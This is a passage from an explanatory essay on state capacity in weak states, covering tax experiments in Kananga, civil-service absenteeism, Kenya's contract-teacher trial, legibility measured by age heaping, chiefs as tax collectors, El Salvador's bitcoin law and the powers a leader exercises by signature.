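Few owners with low bills were likely to have paid because they felt they were getting a bargain. Only 2.8 percent of the owners surveyed knew that the government was giving reductions, and only 16 percent could name the usual fee for their type of house. Owners also responded similarly to the cuts in neighborhoods that the 2016 campaign had covered and in those it had not. If people had been comparing their bills with past ones, the cuts should have worked better in the neighborhoods it had covered.

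Owners with the full bill might have refused to pay because they thought it unfair that their neighbors owed less. But only about 14 percent of respondents claimed any knowledge of their neighbors' bills, and the results barely change when Bergeron and colleagues account for the bills of each owner's five or ten nearest neighbors.

The collectors' behavior is a more serious worry, because they earned money for each payment and could have concentrated on the houses with small bills. The province had prepared for this by varying their pay at random from house to house. Collectors earned a flat 750 francs per payment at some houses and 30 percent of the amount collected at others. They did visit the houses with the lowest bills more often when the pay was flat. But owners responded to the cuts about equally under both pay schemes, so the extra visits can't explain much of that response.

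Collectors might also have taken part of the difference as bribes. The *Supplement to "The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates"* (2024) reports that about 1.9 percent of owners with the usual bill said they had paid a bribe, and that owners whose bill was halved said so less often. People may under-report bribes, but Bergeron and colleagues note that admitting to small ones is not taboo in Kananga.

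The effect of poverty is harder to separate from that of weak enforcement. The owners who responded most to lower bills were those short of cash, and some may have been unable to find 3,000 francs however much they feared a penalty. The revenue-maximizing rate was 75 percent of the usual bill in the top tenth of households, which had more cash and more valuable houses, and 63 percent in the bottom tenth. The ban on partial payment probably made cash shortages matter more, since an owner with only 2,000 francs to spare could not put it toward a bill of 3,000. The evidence from the letters and the collectors shows that enforcement affects how much the government can tax, but not that weak enforcement accounts for the whole limit.

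### How far the result travels

Bergeron and colleagues limit their conclusions to fragile states where hardly anyone pays formal taxes. In middle- and high-income countries, researchers have often found tax rates below the revenue-maximizing level, so a government there could collect more by raising them. Low property tax compliance is common in other countries, though. Studies they cite put it at 7 percent in Haiti, 8 percent in Liberia, 12 percent in Senegal and 25 percent in Ghana, but one cannot tell from these figures whether tax rates there are too high.

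It is puzzling that a government short of money would set a tax rate above the one that raises the most revenue. Bergeron and colleagues suggest that officials may copy rates from other countries without knowing how their own taxpayers will respond. A government might also keep a high rate because it expects to enforce it better later and knows that raising taxes is unpopular. Or officials may want to look as if they are trying hard, since voters and foreign donors can see the rate more easily than the work of the tax office. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If officials are copying rates, good advice could raise a weak state's revenue without any new capacity, but only up to the maximum its existing capacity allows.

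### Why some governments do not build the capacity to tax

The poorest countries collect about 10 percent of GDP in taxes, and rich countries about 40 percent. *Taxation and Development* (Besley and Persson 2013) points out that today's rich countries once collected similarly low shares. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom collected about 12 percent of GDP on average around 1910 and about 46 percent by 2000. Higher statutory rates do not explain the present gap, since across 67 countries in the 1990s, top income tax rates were about the same in rich and poor countries, but the rich countries collected far more. Top rates are a crude measure because they may apply to very few people. Even so, the pattern is consistent with Kananga, where the official fee was a poor guide to what the province received.

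Besley and Persson's term for extractive capacity is fiscal capacity, meaning how much tax a government could raise with its present tax system and powers of enforcement. They treat it as an investment. In their model, people hide part of what they owe for as long as hiding costs them less than the tax they save. A government can make hiding more expensive by paying for inspectors and records today, but the extra revenue arrives only in the next period. It keeps investing until

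v₂ × extra revenue − loss to taxpayers = v₁ × cost today

where v₁ and v₂ are the values the rulers place on a unit of public money now and in the next period. The loss to taxpayers is what they give up because they can no longer hide as much. In a simpler version of the model, from *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), fiscal capacity is an upper limit on the tax rate a government can apply. Bergeron and colleagues regard their experiment as the first rigorous evidence for such a limit, although in Kananga the province could exceed it and lose money.

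Politics affects v₂, the value rulers place on future revenue, because the people who pay for a tax office may not be the ones who spend what it collects. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and whichever governs gives all the revenue to its own members. One franc of revenue per inhabitant is then worth two francs to each member of the ruling group and nothing to anyone else. Rulers who are sure to stay in power value future revenue at 2. If they have a three-in-four chance of losing office, they value it at 0.5 (0.25 × 2), and they may fear that their opponents will use a strong tax office against them. If the constitution requires every government to share revenue equally, the franc is worth 1 to members of both groups.

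Besley and Persson therefore expect states to be weak where power changes hands often and the winner takes everything. Secure rulers may build a strong tax office even if they spend the proceeds on themselves. Rival groups may also agree to build one if they all want what the money will buy, such as defense against an invader.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Countries that have had strong constraints on their executives for more of their history tend to collect more tax, even compared with countries of similar income. Besley and Persson admit that political instability is harder to measure convincingly. The economy also affects how much a government can tax, because a tax office can check a worker's income against her employer's records but has no such records for a street trader.

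Poor countries may be able to raise more tax without waiting for their economies to change. In *No Taxation Without Administration*, Jensen and Weigel (2026) argue that reforming the tax authority can raise revenue even where most business is informal, and that reform may work better where people accept the state's right to tax. *Building tax capacity through better administration* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of their review, shows that countries with more tax officers per head collect more revenue. This correlation can't establish that hiring officers raises revenue, because a government that collects more can also afford to employ more of them.

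## Why government staff do not carry out orders

Homeowners in Kananga were more likely to pay the property tax when they expected trouble for refusing. Government staff similarly consider whether they will get into trouble for neglecting their duties, and many of them work far from anyone who could check on them.

### From the minister to the classroom

Suppose an education minister orders an extra hour of reading every day in every primary school. Her permanent secretary, the official who runs the ministry, sends the instruction to the provincial offices. The provinces brief the district officers, the district officers tell the head teachers, and the head teachers change the timetable. Then the teachers have to give the lesson. The minister may never speak to anyone below the permanent secretary.

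At each of these five links, somebody has to be able to see whether the person below has done the job, reward her if she has, and punish her if she hasn't. A district officer who visits every school but has no say over pay or promotion gives a lazy head teacher little reason to work harder. An officer who can dismiss people but has no fuel for his motorcycle can't visit the schools to find out whom to dismiss. He also needs a reason to make the visits, so someone in the provincial office has to check on him.

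Losses multiply along this chain, as they did with the property tax in the capital. If each of the five links carries out the order 80 percent of the time, about a third of classrooms get the extra hour (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is probably too high because it treats the links as independent, and a head teacher who never sees an inspector has less reason to check on her own staff.

Punishment weakens in the same way. Suppose a teacher can earn $5 by skipping a day of school to give private lessons. An inspector notices one absence in 50, and the ministry acts on one report in four, so she pays a penalty for one missed day in 200. Fear alone will keep her in class only if the penalty costs her more than $1,000 (200 × $5). Doubling the inspections lowers this threshold to $500, which is still a lot of money for a teacher in a poor country.

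These numbers are invented, and many teachers come to work because they care about their pupils or their reputation. But the temptation is fairly common. The World Bank's *Optimizing Instruction Time and Improving Teaching for Better Learning in Cambodia* (2025) notes that many Cambodian primary teachers still take second jobs, which leaves them less time and energy for their students.

### Who is at work on an ordinary day

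Attendance registers are a poor guide to how many staff turn up, because the head teacher who fills them in may be covering for her colleagues or herself and expects few checks. For *Missing in Action* (2006), Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues instead sent enumerators on surprise visits to primary schools and health clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent. In nearly 3,000 Indian government schools, only one head teacher reported that a teacher had been dismissed for repeated absence.

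The World Bank has since run similar surveys in Africa. Enumerators announce a first visit, choose up to ten staff at random from the roster, and later return without warning to check whether they are there. The World Bank's *The Quality of Health and Education Systems Across Africa* combines the results for 7,810 health facilities in nine countries between 2013 and 2018. On the unannounced visit, 43 percent of health workers were absent. The rate was above 50 percent in Kenya's public facilities and below 20 percent in private facilities in Mozambique and Tanzania. This does not necessarily mean that absence has grown worse since the earlier surveys, because Uganda is the only country in both sets.

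The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, cites unannounced visits to 1,600 schools in seven countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 16,543 teachers on the rosters, 23 percent were absent from school and 42 percent were absent from class, so about one in five was at school but not in the classroom. A rule that only required teachers to sign in at the gate would not get these teachers into class. Other teachers are in the classroom but spend part of the lesson on something other than teaching.

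Much of this absence may not be disobedience. Managers of public health facilities described more than 90 percent of absences as authorized. Training and meetings accounted for 21 percent of absences, and official missions for another 11 percent. The World Bank thinks the share of authorized absences is probably too high, because managers may hesitate to report their staff and enumerators could not confirm the reasons. But if the explanations are roughly right, the government sent about a third of the missing workers somewhere else. A health minister could, without punishing anyone, bring some of them back by holding fewer courses.

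Each absence does more harm where there are few staff. *Human Resource Challenges in Health Systems*, which draws on surveys of health workers in ten African countries, reports that half of health centers and health posts have at most one clinical worker assigned to them. When that worker is away, whether at a training course or a second job, nobody can treat the patients.

The health surveys stop in 2018, so they do not cover the years since the pandemic. The problem has not disappeared, since the World Bank was still advising Cambodia in 2025 to reduce teacher absenteeism. Proposed remedies include coaching, digital pay (so teachers don't have to travel to collect their wages) and electronic monitoring, but the Center for Global Development says the evidence on what works at scale is at an early stage.

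### One contract, two employers

In a trial in Kenya, the government and a charity ran the same program. This tested whether another employer would get more out of the same people, which surprise visits cannot show.

Kenya's education ministry reported a shortage of 61,000 civil service teachers at the start of 2011, across about 20,000 primary schools. A hiring freeze kept the ministry from filling the gap with civil servants, who earned an average of $261 a month in 2009. The government decided to pay for teachers on short contracts instead. They cost less, and in theory a school can keep the good ones and let the others go. Earlier trials in western Kenya and in India had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

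*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the education ministry ran a contract-teacher program. The researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. One group received no contract teachers. The ministry ran the program in the second group, and World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international charity, ran it in the third, using the same contracts and timetable. The teachers started in June 2010 and worked in second and third grade for up to 17 months. The same enumerators tested pupils in English and mathematics in all three groups, before the program and near its end.

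| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores, allowing for earlier scores | +0.18 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Effect without that adjustment | +0.15 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Schools that ever hired a contract teacher | 86% | 88% |
| Average months with a teacher, of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers present when enumerators visited | 73% | 63% |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
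| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

A gain of 0.18 standard deviations (SD) would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 57th percentile, which is a good result for one extra teacher shared between two grades. Under the government, pupils gained almost nothing.

The size of the gap depends on the adjustment in the first row. Before the trial, pupils in the government's group had somewhat higher scores than those in the charity's group, especially in second grade. Without an adjustment for this head start, the two programs look similar and neither clearly had an effect. Bold and colleagues checked the random draw and the tests and found no sign of a fault, so they treat the head start as chance and adjust for it, which seems right. The adjusted gap is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the evidence that the charity did better is fairly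 good but not overwhelming.

A shortage of teachers did not cause the government's failure. The government filled posts at as many schools as the charity did, although its posts stayed empty a little longer, and its recruits had more education on average. Two-thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school committee members, compared with 37 percent of the charity's recruits. Pupils of well-connected teachers learned no less than other pupils, even though the hiring looks like favoritism.

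Late pay is a more likely cause. Each extra month of delay was associated with a test score gain 0.057 standard deviations smaller, about a third of the gap between the two programs. Weak supervision may also have mattered. The ministry had limited power to direct the district officials it relied on, and its school inspections were weak before the trial. At that time, about a quarter of civil service teachers were absent, and Kenya's anti-corruption commission estimated that the payroll included 32,000 teachers who did not exist. But the government's schools had only slightly fewer monitoring visits than the charity's, and the link between visits and test scores is too imprecise to show whether supervision mattered.

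The rest of the explanation is political. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the ministry hired 18,000 more contract teachers nationwide under pressure from outside. The national teachers' union sued and then called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those on government contracts seem to have expected to benefit too. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about whether the school will renew her contract.

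Test scores fit this account. In the government's program, the effect on scores was about 0.29 standard deviations lower where the contract teacher or the school had contact with the union, and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 teachers worked in the same school. Neither made a difference in the charity's program. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half the gap to the political backlash. They call this evidence suggestive because union contact was not random, and schools that had it may have differed in other ways.

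The trial involved both a lack of capacity and resistance. Pay might have arrived late even if every official had done his best, and the payroll would still have been slow if a president had broken the strike. The union, however, chose to resist, and a leader could have bargained with it or overridden it.

The president also could not have solved the problem by handing the schools to the charity World Vision, which worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts. The ministry's yearly budget for primary education was $731 million, while foreign aid to Kenyan primary schools through all charities came to about $4 million.

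### The form without the function

The researchers also varied the terms of the contracts, with some jobs paying $121 a month and the rest $67. In half of the schools with a contract teacher, the ministry or the charity chose and paid the teacher centrally, while in the other half the school's management committee chose and paid the teacher. Half of the committees also received training in how to oversee the teacher. Under the government, the best combination was central hiring, high pay and a trained committee, which raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. Only four schools had this combination, so the exact size of the gain is unreliable, but the result suggests that the government could use contract teachers effectively if it got hiring, pay and oversight right.

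The national program left those details out. Its 18,000 teachers had contracts, but schools could not renew them, and the committees received no training. The program kept only the visible part, a teacher on a fixed-term contract in nearly every school. Bold and colleagues have no test scores for the national program. The nearest equivalent in the trial, central hiring and high pay without training, did worst of the eight combinations the government tried, although this result too comes from four schools.

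Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that governments often copy the outward form of a capable institution without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after the harmless snakes that predators avoid because they look like venomous ones. The donors, voters and superiors a ministry depends on can see whether it has passed a modern procurement law or set up an independent inspectorate, but they can't easily tell whether its services are improving. The ministry can therefore keep its funding and reputation by making such changes, while an official who tries something unfamiliar that might work better takes a risk for no reward. Andrews and his coauthors call the result a capability trap, in which a government keeps reforming without getting better at carrying out its policies.

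Reformers can make matters worse by giving a new organization tasks before it can handle them. A tax office that could have learned to bill a few hundred large firms may fail if it has to bill every household in its first year. Staff who cannot meet their targets learn to report falsely that they have met them.

In a state with low capacity, a president can set up an anti-corruption commission by decree and have its director and building in place within months. But the decree does little to make staff investigate thousands of officials, some of whom have powerful friends.

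The theory is persuasive as a description but hard to test, because a new law can also fail to produce results when the money runs out. In Kenya, the fight with the union, rather than mimicry, could explain why the national program took the shape it did. The trap also need not affect a whole state, because agencies in one country can differ greatly. In Ethiopia, according to the World Bank's *Rethinking state capacity*, some public institutions hire almost everyone through interviews and others hire nobody that way. Interviews can also be mimicry, because an agency can hold them and still appoint a minister's relative.

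### Projects that the staff could have finished

Studies of public works in Nigeria and Ghana suggest that a clinic may be left half-built even when the state is able to finish it.

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared agencies within the Nigerian civil service. They measured the progress of 4,700 public projects using independent engineers' assessments rather than the agencies' own reports, and surveyed how the responsible agencies managed their staff. Agencies that gave officials more room to make decisions about their work completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

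The monitoring result seems to contradict the idea that officials at each link in the chain must observe, reward and punish those at the next. The reason may partly be that much of this work is discretionary in Pritchett and Woolcock's sense. An engineer in charge of a rural water project has to deal with bad ground and late deliveries, and if her superior judges her by her paperwork, she may do it very well without supplying any water. It is also uncertain which way the cause runs, because a minister may send more inspectors to agencies that are already failing. Rasul and Rogger did not assign management styles at random, so a leader could not count on raising completion rates just by withdrawing inspectors.

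If giving officials more autonomy causes them to complete more projects, a leader could get more done without hiring anyone, by giving projects to better-run agencies and replacing managers who control their staff too tightly. Officials with more autonomy may finish more boreholes, but they will also have more say over where the boreholes go. This would suit a president who wants clean water in general, but not one who wants every borehole in the districts that voted for him.

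Ghana's unfinished projects seem to result more from politics than from poor management. Martin Williams (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, assembled records of more than 14,000 small projects such as schools and latrines. He estimates that local governments never complete about a third of the projects they start, and that these projects use up nearly a fifth of all local government investment. He attributes this to bargaining among local politicians who cannot hold one another to an agreement. He found that the evidence did not fit the usual explanations, corruption and the trading of favors for votes, as well.

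Governments can leave buildings half finished when politicians don't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose a council can afford one school a year, and three of its members each want a school in their own area. Building them one at a time would finish all three in three years. But the member whose turn comes last has reason to fear that the others will drop the deal once they have their schools, so he refuses to wait. The council splits the money and starts all three. A year later an election brings in new members, who spend the next budget on their own projects. All three schools are left at the foundations, although the council has spent enough to build one.

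The people involved already have the skill and money to build a school, so more engineers would not help. The council needs a way to bind itself to its promises, such as a rule that it must pay for existing projects before it starts new ones. Williams found that fiscal institutions can raise completion rates.

A national leader might be able to quickly impose a rule limiting new projects, since it takes a decision about budgets and a few people to enforce it. Despotic power would help her do this, though it would not help her fix a slow payroll. But local politicians start new projects because they need something to show their supporters, and a president who depends on those politicians may not be able to risk stopping them.

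## What a government cannot see or reach

Even a ministry with honest, well-paid staff cannot send a tax bill to someone whose name and address it does not have. If it has them, the bill may still go unpaid because the person lives two days' travel from the nearest official or obeys the local landlord rather than the law.

### Orders without addressees

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott made legibility a central idea in the study of the state. A society is more legible the more usable records its government has of its people, land and firms. Without these records, officials cannot tell whom an order applies to. A decree that every child must start school at six achieves little if nobody has recorded when the children were born. Scott stressed that a government needs such records whether it wants to help people or plunder them, since a vaccination campaign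 and a military draft both start from a list of people.

Villagers usually know a lot about their own land, but not in a form that a tax office can use. *The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) gives Scott's example of a village where anyone may gather firewood for the family but nobody may sell it. In a bad year, the village may send childless wives back to their parents. To apply such rules, people need to know who is related to whom. A tax collector wants one name for each field and an estimate of its yield. States therefore drew cadastral maps, which mark out every plot, and linked each plot to a name in a register.

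In the 1920s, the Soviet government banned child marriage in Central Asia and required couples to register their marriages with proof of age. But many families had a mullah perform the marriage in private and did not report births to the state. An official who suspected that a bride was underage would have had no birth record to prove it. Lee and Zhang note that the new family laws had little effect outside the main towns.

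### Measuring legibility from people's ages

Lee and Zhang estimate how much contact people have with the state from the ages they report in a census. People tend to learn their exact age when they need it to enroll in school, vote or claim a pension. A birth certificate and the arithmetic they learn at school help them keep track of it. People with none of these often guess, and their guesses cluster on ages ending in 0 or 5.

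The measure is an index that the demographer Robert Myers devised in 1940. If everyone reported their true age, about 10 percent of ages would end in each digit. The index adds up how far the actual shares are from 10 percent and halves the total:

M = ½ (|p₀ − 10| + |p₁ − 10| + … + |p₉ − 10|)

where p₀ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in 0, p₁ the percentage whose age ends in 1, and so on. Suppose a census finds these shares:

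| Last digit of age | Share of people | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15 |
| 5 | 19% | 9 |
| Each of the other eight digits | 7% | 3 (24 for all eight) |

The distances add up to 48, and M is half of that, 24. Halving the sum avoids double counting, because every person who wrongly reports an age ending in 0 is also missing from another digit. At least 24 percent of these people must have given an age with the wrong last digit. If everyone gave an age ending in 0, M would reach its maximum of 90.

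Before applying the formula, Myers corrected for deaths. Because some people die each year, there are normally more people aged 20 than 29, so a count of everyone from 20 to 79 would include slightly too many ages ending in zero even if all the ages were right. Myers therefore repeated the count for ages 21 to 80, then 22 to 81, and so on up to 29 to 88, and added the ten counts together. Each digit starts the range once, which roughly cancels the effect of deaths.

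On the index, Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census and France 0.3 in 2006, while Sierra Leone scored 22 in 2004. Across 49 countries, the index correlates at −0.72 with the share of births that parents register, and the correlation is nearly as strong after Lee and Zhang control for national income. Some poor states did far better than their income would predict, notably China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991. Pakistan in 1973 did worst relative to its income.

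A low score doesn't guarantee that people know their ages. If people in their twenties favored odd numbers and people in their thirties favored even ones, the errors would cancel out. Census workers may also invent ages for households they never visited. It is also uncertain how much age clustering reflects the state. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, who studied Italy's 1871 census, note that economic historians usually treat it as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists and social historians put more weight on state capacity and culture. The index can separate Sierra Leone from Switzerland, but I would not use it to rank two countries with similar scores. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2019), in *The Lay of the Land*, avoid the problem by scoring 85 states on measures such as whether they run a regular census and keep population registers, but a register can be years out of date.

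Better records seem to help a state collect taxes, but they may not be enough. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer find that information capacity contributes to fiscal capacity, using statistics from many countries and the histories of Argentina and Chile. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) uses Napoleon's land register in France to argue that when politics is unstable, such records may raise revenue only at the local level. A government also has to act on what it learns, for example by finding a nurse for a clinic that has none. Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, looked at government databases of schools and clinics and found that not much happened once a school or clinic became legible.

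### Distance and thin settlement

A state may know where people live and still find it too expensive to reach them. Suppose an official on a motorcycle can cover everything within 10 kilometers of her office, about 314 square kilometers. At 200 people per square kilometer, she can serve about 63,000 people. At five per square kilometer, she can serve only about 1,600, so the state needs 40 times as many officials for the same population.

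Jeffrey Herbst applied this kind of reasoning to a continent in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Much of Africa had plenty of land and few people, so a ruler had to spend a lot to extend his authority into the countryside and got little in return. Herbst also argued that difficult terrain and thin settlement discouraged wars between states. African rulers therefore had less reason to build the tax offices and armies that European rulers had built largely to fight such wars.

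It is hard to dispute that distance makes a country more difficult to govern, but the argument about war is weaker. *Weak States and State Building* (Acemoglu, 2026) cites work by Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson on historical societies, which found that such ideas explain little in Africa. A sparse population also does not always make a state weak. Mongolia is one of the most sparsely populated countries in the world, yet it had far fewer excess deaths than Peru during the pandemic. It helps that nearly half of Mongolians live in the capital.

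### Strongmen, and rulers who fear their own officials

Joel Migdal argued in *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988) that where the state barely reaches, people often obey landlords, chiefs, moneylenders and clan leaders instead, because these leaders control what people need to survive. Suppose a law sets a minimum wage for farm work. A laborer who rents his house from the landowner and borrows from him before each harvest could lose both the house and the loan if he reports the landowner for underpaying him. He will probably keep quiet, since reporting might bring him only a slightly higher wage after a long wait.

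Sending more officials may not solve this. An official posted to the district needs the landowner's cooperation to keep order and spend his budget, so he has reason to overlook the wage law. The capital may then receive reports that everything is going well.

Migdal also argued that rulers deliberately weaken their own agencies. An agency that can carry out orders across the whole country has staff, money and supporters, and its head could use them against the president. Suppose a strong tax agency would bring a president an extra $10 million a year but raise his yearly risk of losing office by 3 percentage points. If he values staying in office at $500 million, the added risk costs him $15 million a year (0.03 × $500 million), so he is better off without the agency. A president can weaken an agency by moving its head to another post every year or two, which keeps the head from building a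 following. He can also appoint loyal people instead of able ones, or give two agencies the same job so that each keeps the other in check.

In Besley and Persson's model, rulers invest too little in the state because a rival group may later control it. Migdal argues that rulers also fear the people they appointed. A president in this position may want taxes collected but still refuse to build an office that could collect them.

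Some historical research fits Migdal's claim but doesn't test it directly. Broadstreet describes work by Peng Peng on seventeenth-century China, where the court relied more on patronage to appoint officials during crises, when it most needed people it could trust, and more on merit in peacetime. It also describes Francisco Garfias's research on Mexico, where the government redistributed more land and hired more bureaucrats in the places where the Great Depression hit landowners' crops hardest. Garfias's explanation is that rulers hold back from building capacity while a rich elite threatens to seize power. That threat came from outside the government, however, so the Chinese case is closer to what Migdal had in mind.

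### City chiefs as tax collectors

A leader who can't replace local notables can try to use them. In the 2018 campaign that tested lower tax bills in Kananga, the provincial government also tested who should collect the money. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Local Elites as State Capacity*.

Each neighborhood in Kananga has one or more city chiefs, respected long-time residents nominated by elders and approved by the government. Chiefs settle disputes and organize unpaid work on roads and bridges. The government randomly divided 356 neighborhoods, with about 45,000 properties, among several ways of collecting the tax. In some, state collectors went from door to door. In an equal number, the local chief and an assistant did the same job with the same training, rules and pay. In a third, smaller group, state collectors consulted the chief before making their follow-up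 visits.

Where chiefs collected, 9.5 percent of owners paid, compared with 6.3 percent where state collectors worked alone, and revenue was 44 percent higher. This is a large improvement for a change that required no new technology, but more than nine in ten owners still did not pay.

Chiefs might have done better because they worked harder, because people respected or feared them, or because they knew whom to ask. Balán and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Owners reported about as many follow-up visits from chiefs as from state collectors, so chiefs don't seem to have worked harder. While drawing up the property register, all collectors had to call at every house in order and ask for payment, so they could not choose whom to visit. Chiefs collected no more than state collectors at that stage, although their authority over their neighbors should still have helped them. Few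 people paid during registration, so this is a rather weak test.

The consultations are better evidence. For half a day, the chief went through the register line by line with the state collectors and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay. The collectors then made no more visits than uninformed collectors did, but they chose different houses, and compliance was about 2.2 percentage points higher, roughly two-thirds of the chiefs' own advantage. The advice seems to have worked better when the chief had done well in a quiz about 12 randomly chosen residents. Local knowledge probably explains most of the chiefs' advantage, and chiefs may also have known things they could not pass on in half a day, such as what time of day an owner has cash.

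Chiefs also took more bribes. Owners were 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points more likely to report an informal payment where chiefs collected, depending on the question, although one survey taken soon after collection found no clear difference. Nearly all the bribes reported in that survey were paid instead of the tax. The most common bribe was 1,000 francs, a third of the usual bill for an ordinary house. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should prefer state collectors only if it considers a dollar of bribes at least 15 times as bad as a dollar of revenue is good. They found no sign that people trusted the government less under chiefs, and chiefs were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled owners correctly.

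### What a leader gives up by using intermediaries

Chiefs had little reason to refuse the task in the trial, since they kept a share of what they collected. But if the governor ordered them to evict people from their neighborhoods or to report his critics, he could not assume that they would do it. Chiefs answer first to their neighbors, and they trusted the provincial government less than the state collectors did. The governor would also have few ways to punish them, since chiefs often hold their position for life and the government very rarely removes one.

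Unless collectors write down what the chief tells them, the tax office also has to ask him again the next year, and he can ask for more in return. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) argues that a ruler who governs through local elites has to give them revenue and control. It adds that the ruler gains little from a census or a tax office while these elites remain in charge, so he may never collect the information that would let him govern without them.

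Better information can make a government less dependent on local elites. In colonial Mexico, miners adopted a new way of refining silver with mercury. The Spanish Crown had a monopoly on mercury, so its sales gave officials a good idea of how much silver each district produced. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* finds that direct rule then spread faster in mining districts than elsewhere, and that the Crown later invested more in information there. Local elites could no longer hide as much of what they produced, so the Crown had less need to leave them in charge.

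### A currency that people would not use

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, faced few political obstacles when he made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. His party held two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which had just dismissed the judges of the constitutional court. Bitcoin joined the US dollar, the country's currency since 2001, when the law took effect on 7 September. The law required every business to accept bitcoin from any customer who offered it.

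El Salvador's government quickly launched a payment app called Chivo, installed about 200 cash machines and gave $30 in bitcoin to each citizen who signed up. The app charged no fees, and drivers who paid with it got cheaper gasoline. For *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022) surveyed 1,800 households face to face in February 2022 to find out how people used the app.

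| | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who knew about Chivo | 68% |
| Adults who kept using it after spending the $30 | about 20% |
| Adults who kept using it for bitcoin | under 10% |
| Firms that accepted bitcoin | about 20% |
| Firms with any sales in bitcoin | 11.4% |
| Sales paid in bitcoin | 4.9% |

Just over half of all adults tried to download the app, mostly for the bonus. Forty percent of downloads happened in the first month and almost none in early 2022. People who knew about the app but had not tried it most often said they preferred cash or did not trust the system. The figures for firms are less reliable than those for households because they come from respondents who owned a business or knew how their employer took payment. But two separate business surveys found that 10 and 14 percent of firms had made sales in bitcoin, close to Alvarez and colleagues' figure.

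Firms that refused bitcoin were breaking the law and risked penalties. Stricter enforcement might have persuaded more of them to accept it, but it could not have made customers pay with it, because the law didn't require them to. A currency is also of little use to someone whose friends and shops don't use it. Alvarez and colleagues found that people were about 25 percentage points more likely to try Chivo if all their close friends and relatives had downloaded it than if none had. Salvadorans already had dollars that everyone accepted, so most had no reason to adopt bitcoin before others did. In April 2022, the Central African Republic also made bitcoin legal tender.

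El Salvador's legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary in January 2025, as part of a $1.4 billion loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Bitcóin en El Salvador* (Ayala, 2026) describes this as a retreat that Bukele made reluctantly. Crypto wallets carried only 0.69 percent of total money transfers from Salvadorans abroad in the first seven months of 2026, although Bukele had hoped bitcoin would make these transfers easier, according to Infobae's *El Salvador cumple cinco años de la Ley Bitcoin* (2026). The government has also handed control of Chivo to a private operator, as Canal 12's *FMI concluye segunda y tercera revisión de acuerdo con El Salvador* reports.

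The state's own holdings kept growing, reaching 7,764 bitcoins worth about $630 million. In November 2025, it acquired 1,090 in a single day, according to *IWF*, a Swiss news report from CVJ.CH. In documents it gave the IMF, the government said private donors had paid for everything it added after June 2025. Whoever paid, a few officials could build up the reserve without shopkeepers or customers having to change what they did.

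## What the leader of a weak state can still do

A few officials could add to El Salvador's bitcoin reserve without help from the shopkeepers who refused to take the currency. Leaders of weak states have other powers that need hardly any staff at home, because foreign companies, banks and governments treat the leader's signature as binding on the country.

### Powers exercised by signature

A president who cannot tax the houses in her capital can still sell a foreign company the right to mine gold in a distant province. She doesn't need to know who lives there or send a tax collector. The company brings its own engineers, machines and guards. Foreign courts and customs officers will treat the exported gold as the company's property because a recognized government granted the license. Her officials only have to draft the contract and check that the fee arrives.

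| Power | Who has to honor it | What it takes at home |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, oil and logging concessions | Foreign companies, buyers and courts | A contract and safe access to the site |
| Borrowing in the country's name | Banks, bondholders and other lenders | A finance minister who can sign |
| Recognizing another government | That government | A diplomatic note |
| Votes in international bodies | The other members | One delegate |
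| Registering foreign ships | Shipowners and ports | A maritime law and someone to keep the register |
| Leasing land or military bases | The tenant | Control of the site |

Some of these powers hardly depend on the size or strength of the state. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 inhabitants, has the same single vote in the United Nations General Assembly as India. In January 2024 Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Liberia has one of the world's largest shipping registries, which a company based in the United States runs for it. Djibouti rents land for bases to the United States, France, China and Japan, and can collect that income without sending tax collectors to households.

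### Why outsiders honor the signature

By 1982, the governments of Angola, Chad, Uganda and several other African countries had at times lost control of large parts of their territory, yet none of the countries had broken up. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of statehood. A government has empirical statehood if it can issue orders and enforce them throughout its territory. It has juridical statehood if other states recognize it as independent within agreed borders.

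Transkei and Lesotho both had empirical statehood, but only Lesotho had legal statehood. South Africa's apartheid government set up Transkei as a nominally independent homeland for black South Africans. Jackson and Rosberg judge that it was as much a state in the empirical sense as some other African territories, but only South Africa recognized it, so it had none of the rights of a state. Lesotho, a former British territory surrounded by South Africa, had all of those rights because it became independent with the consent of other states.

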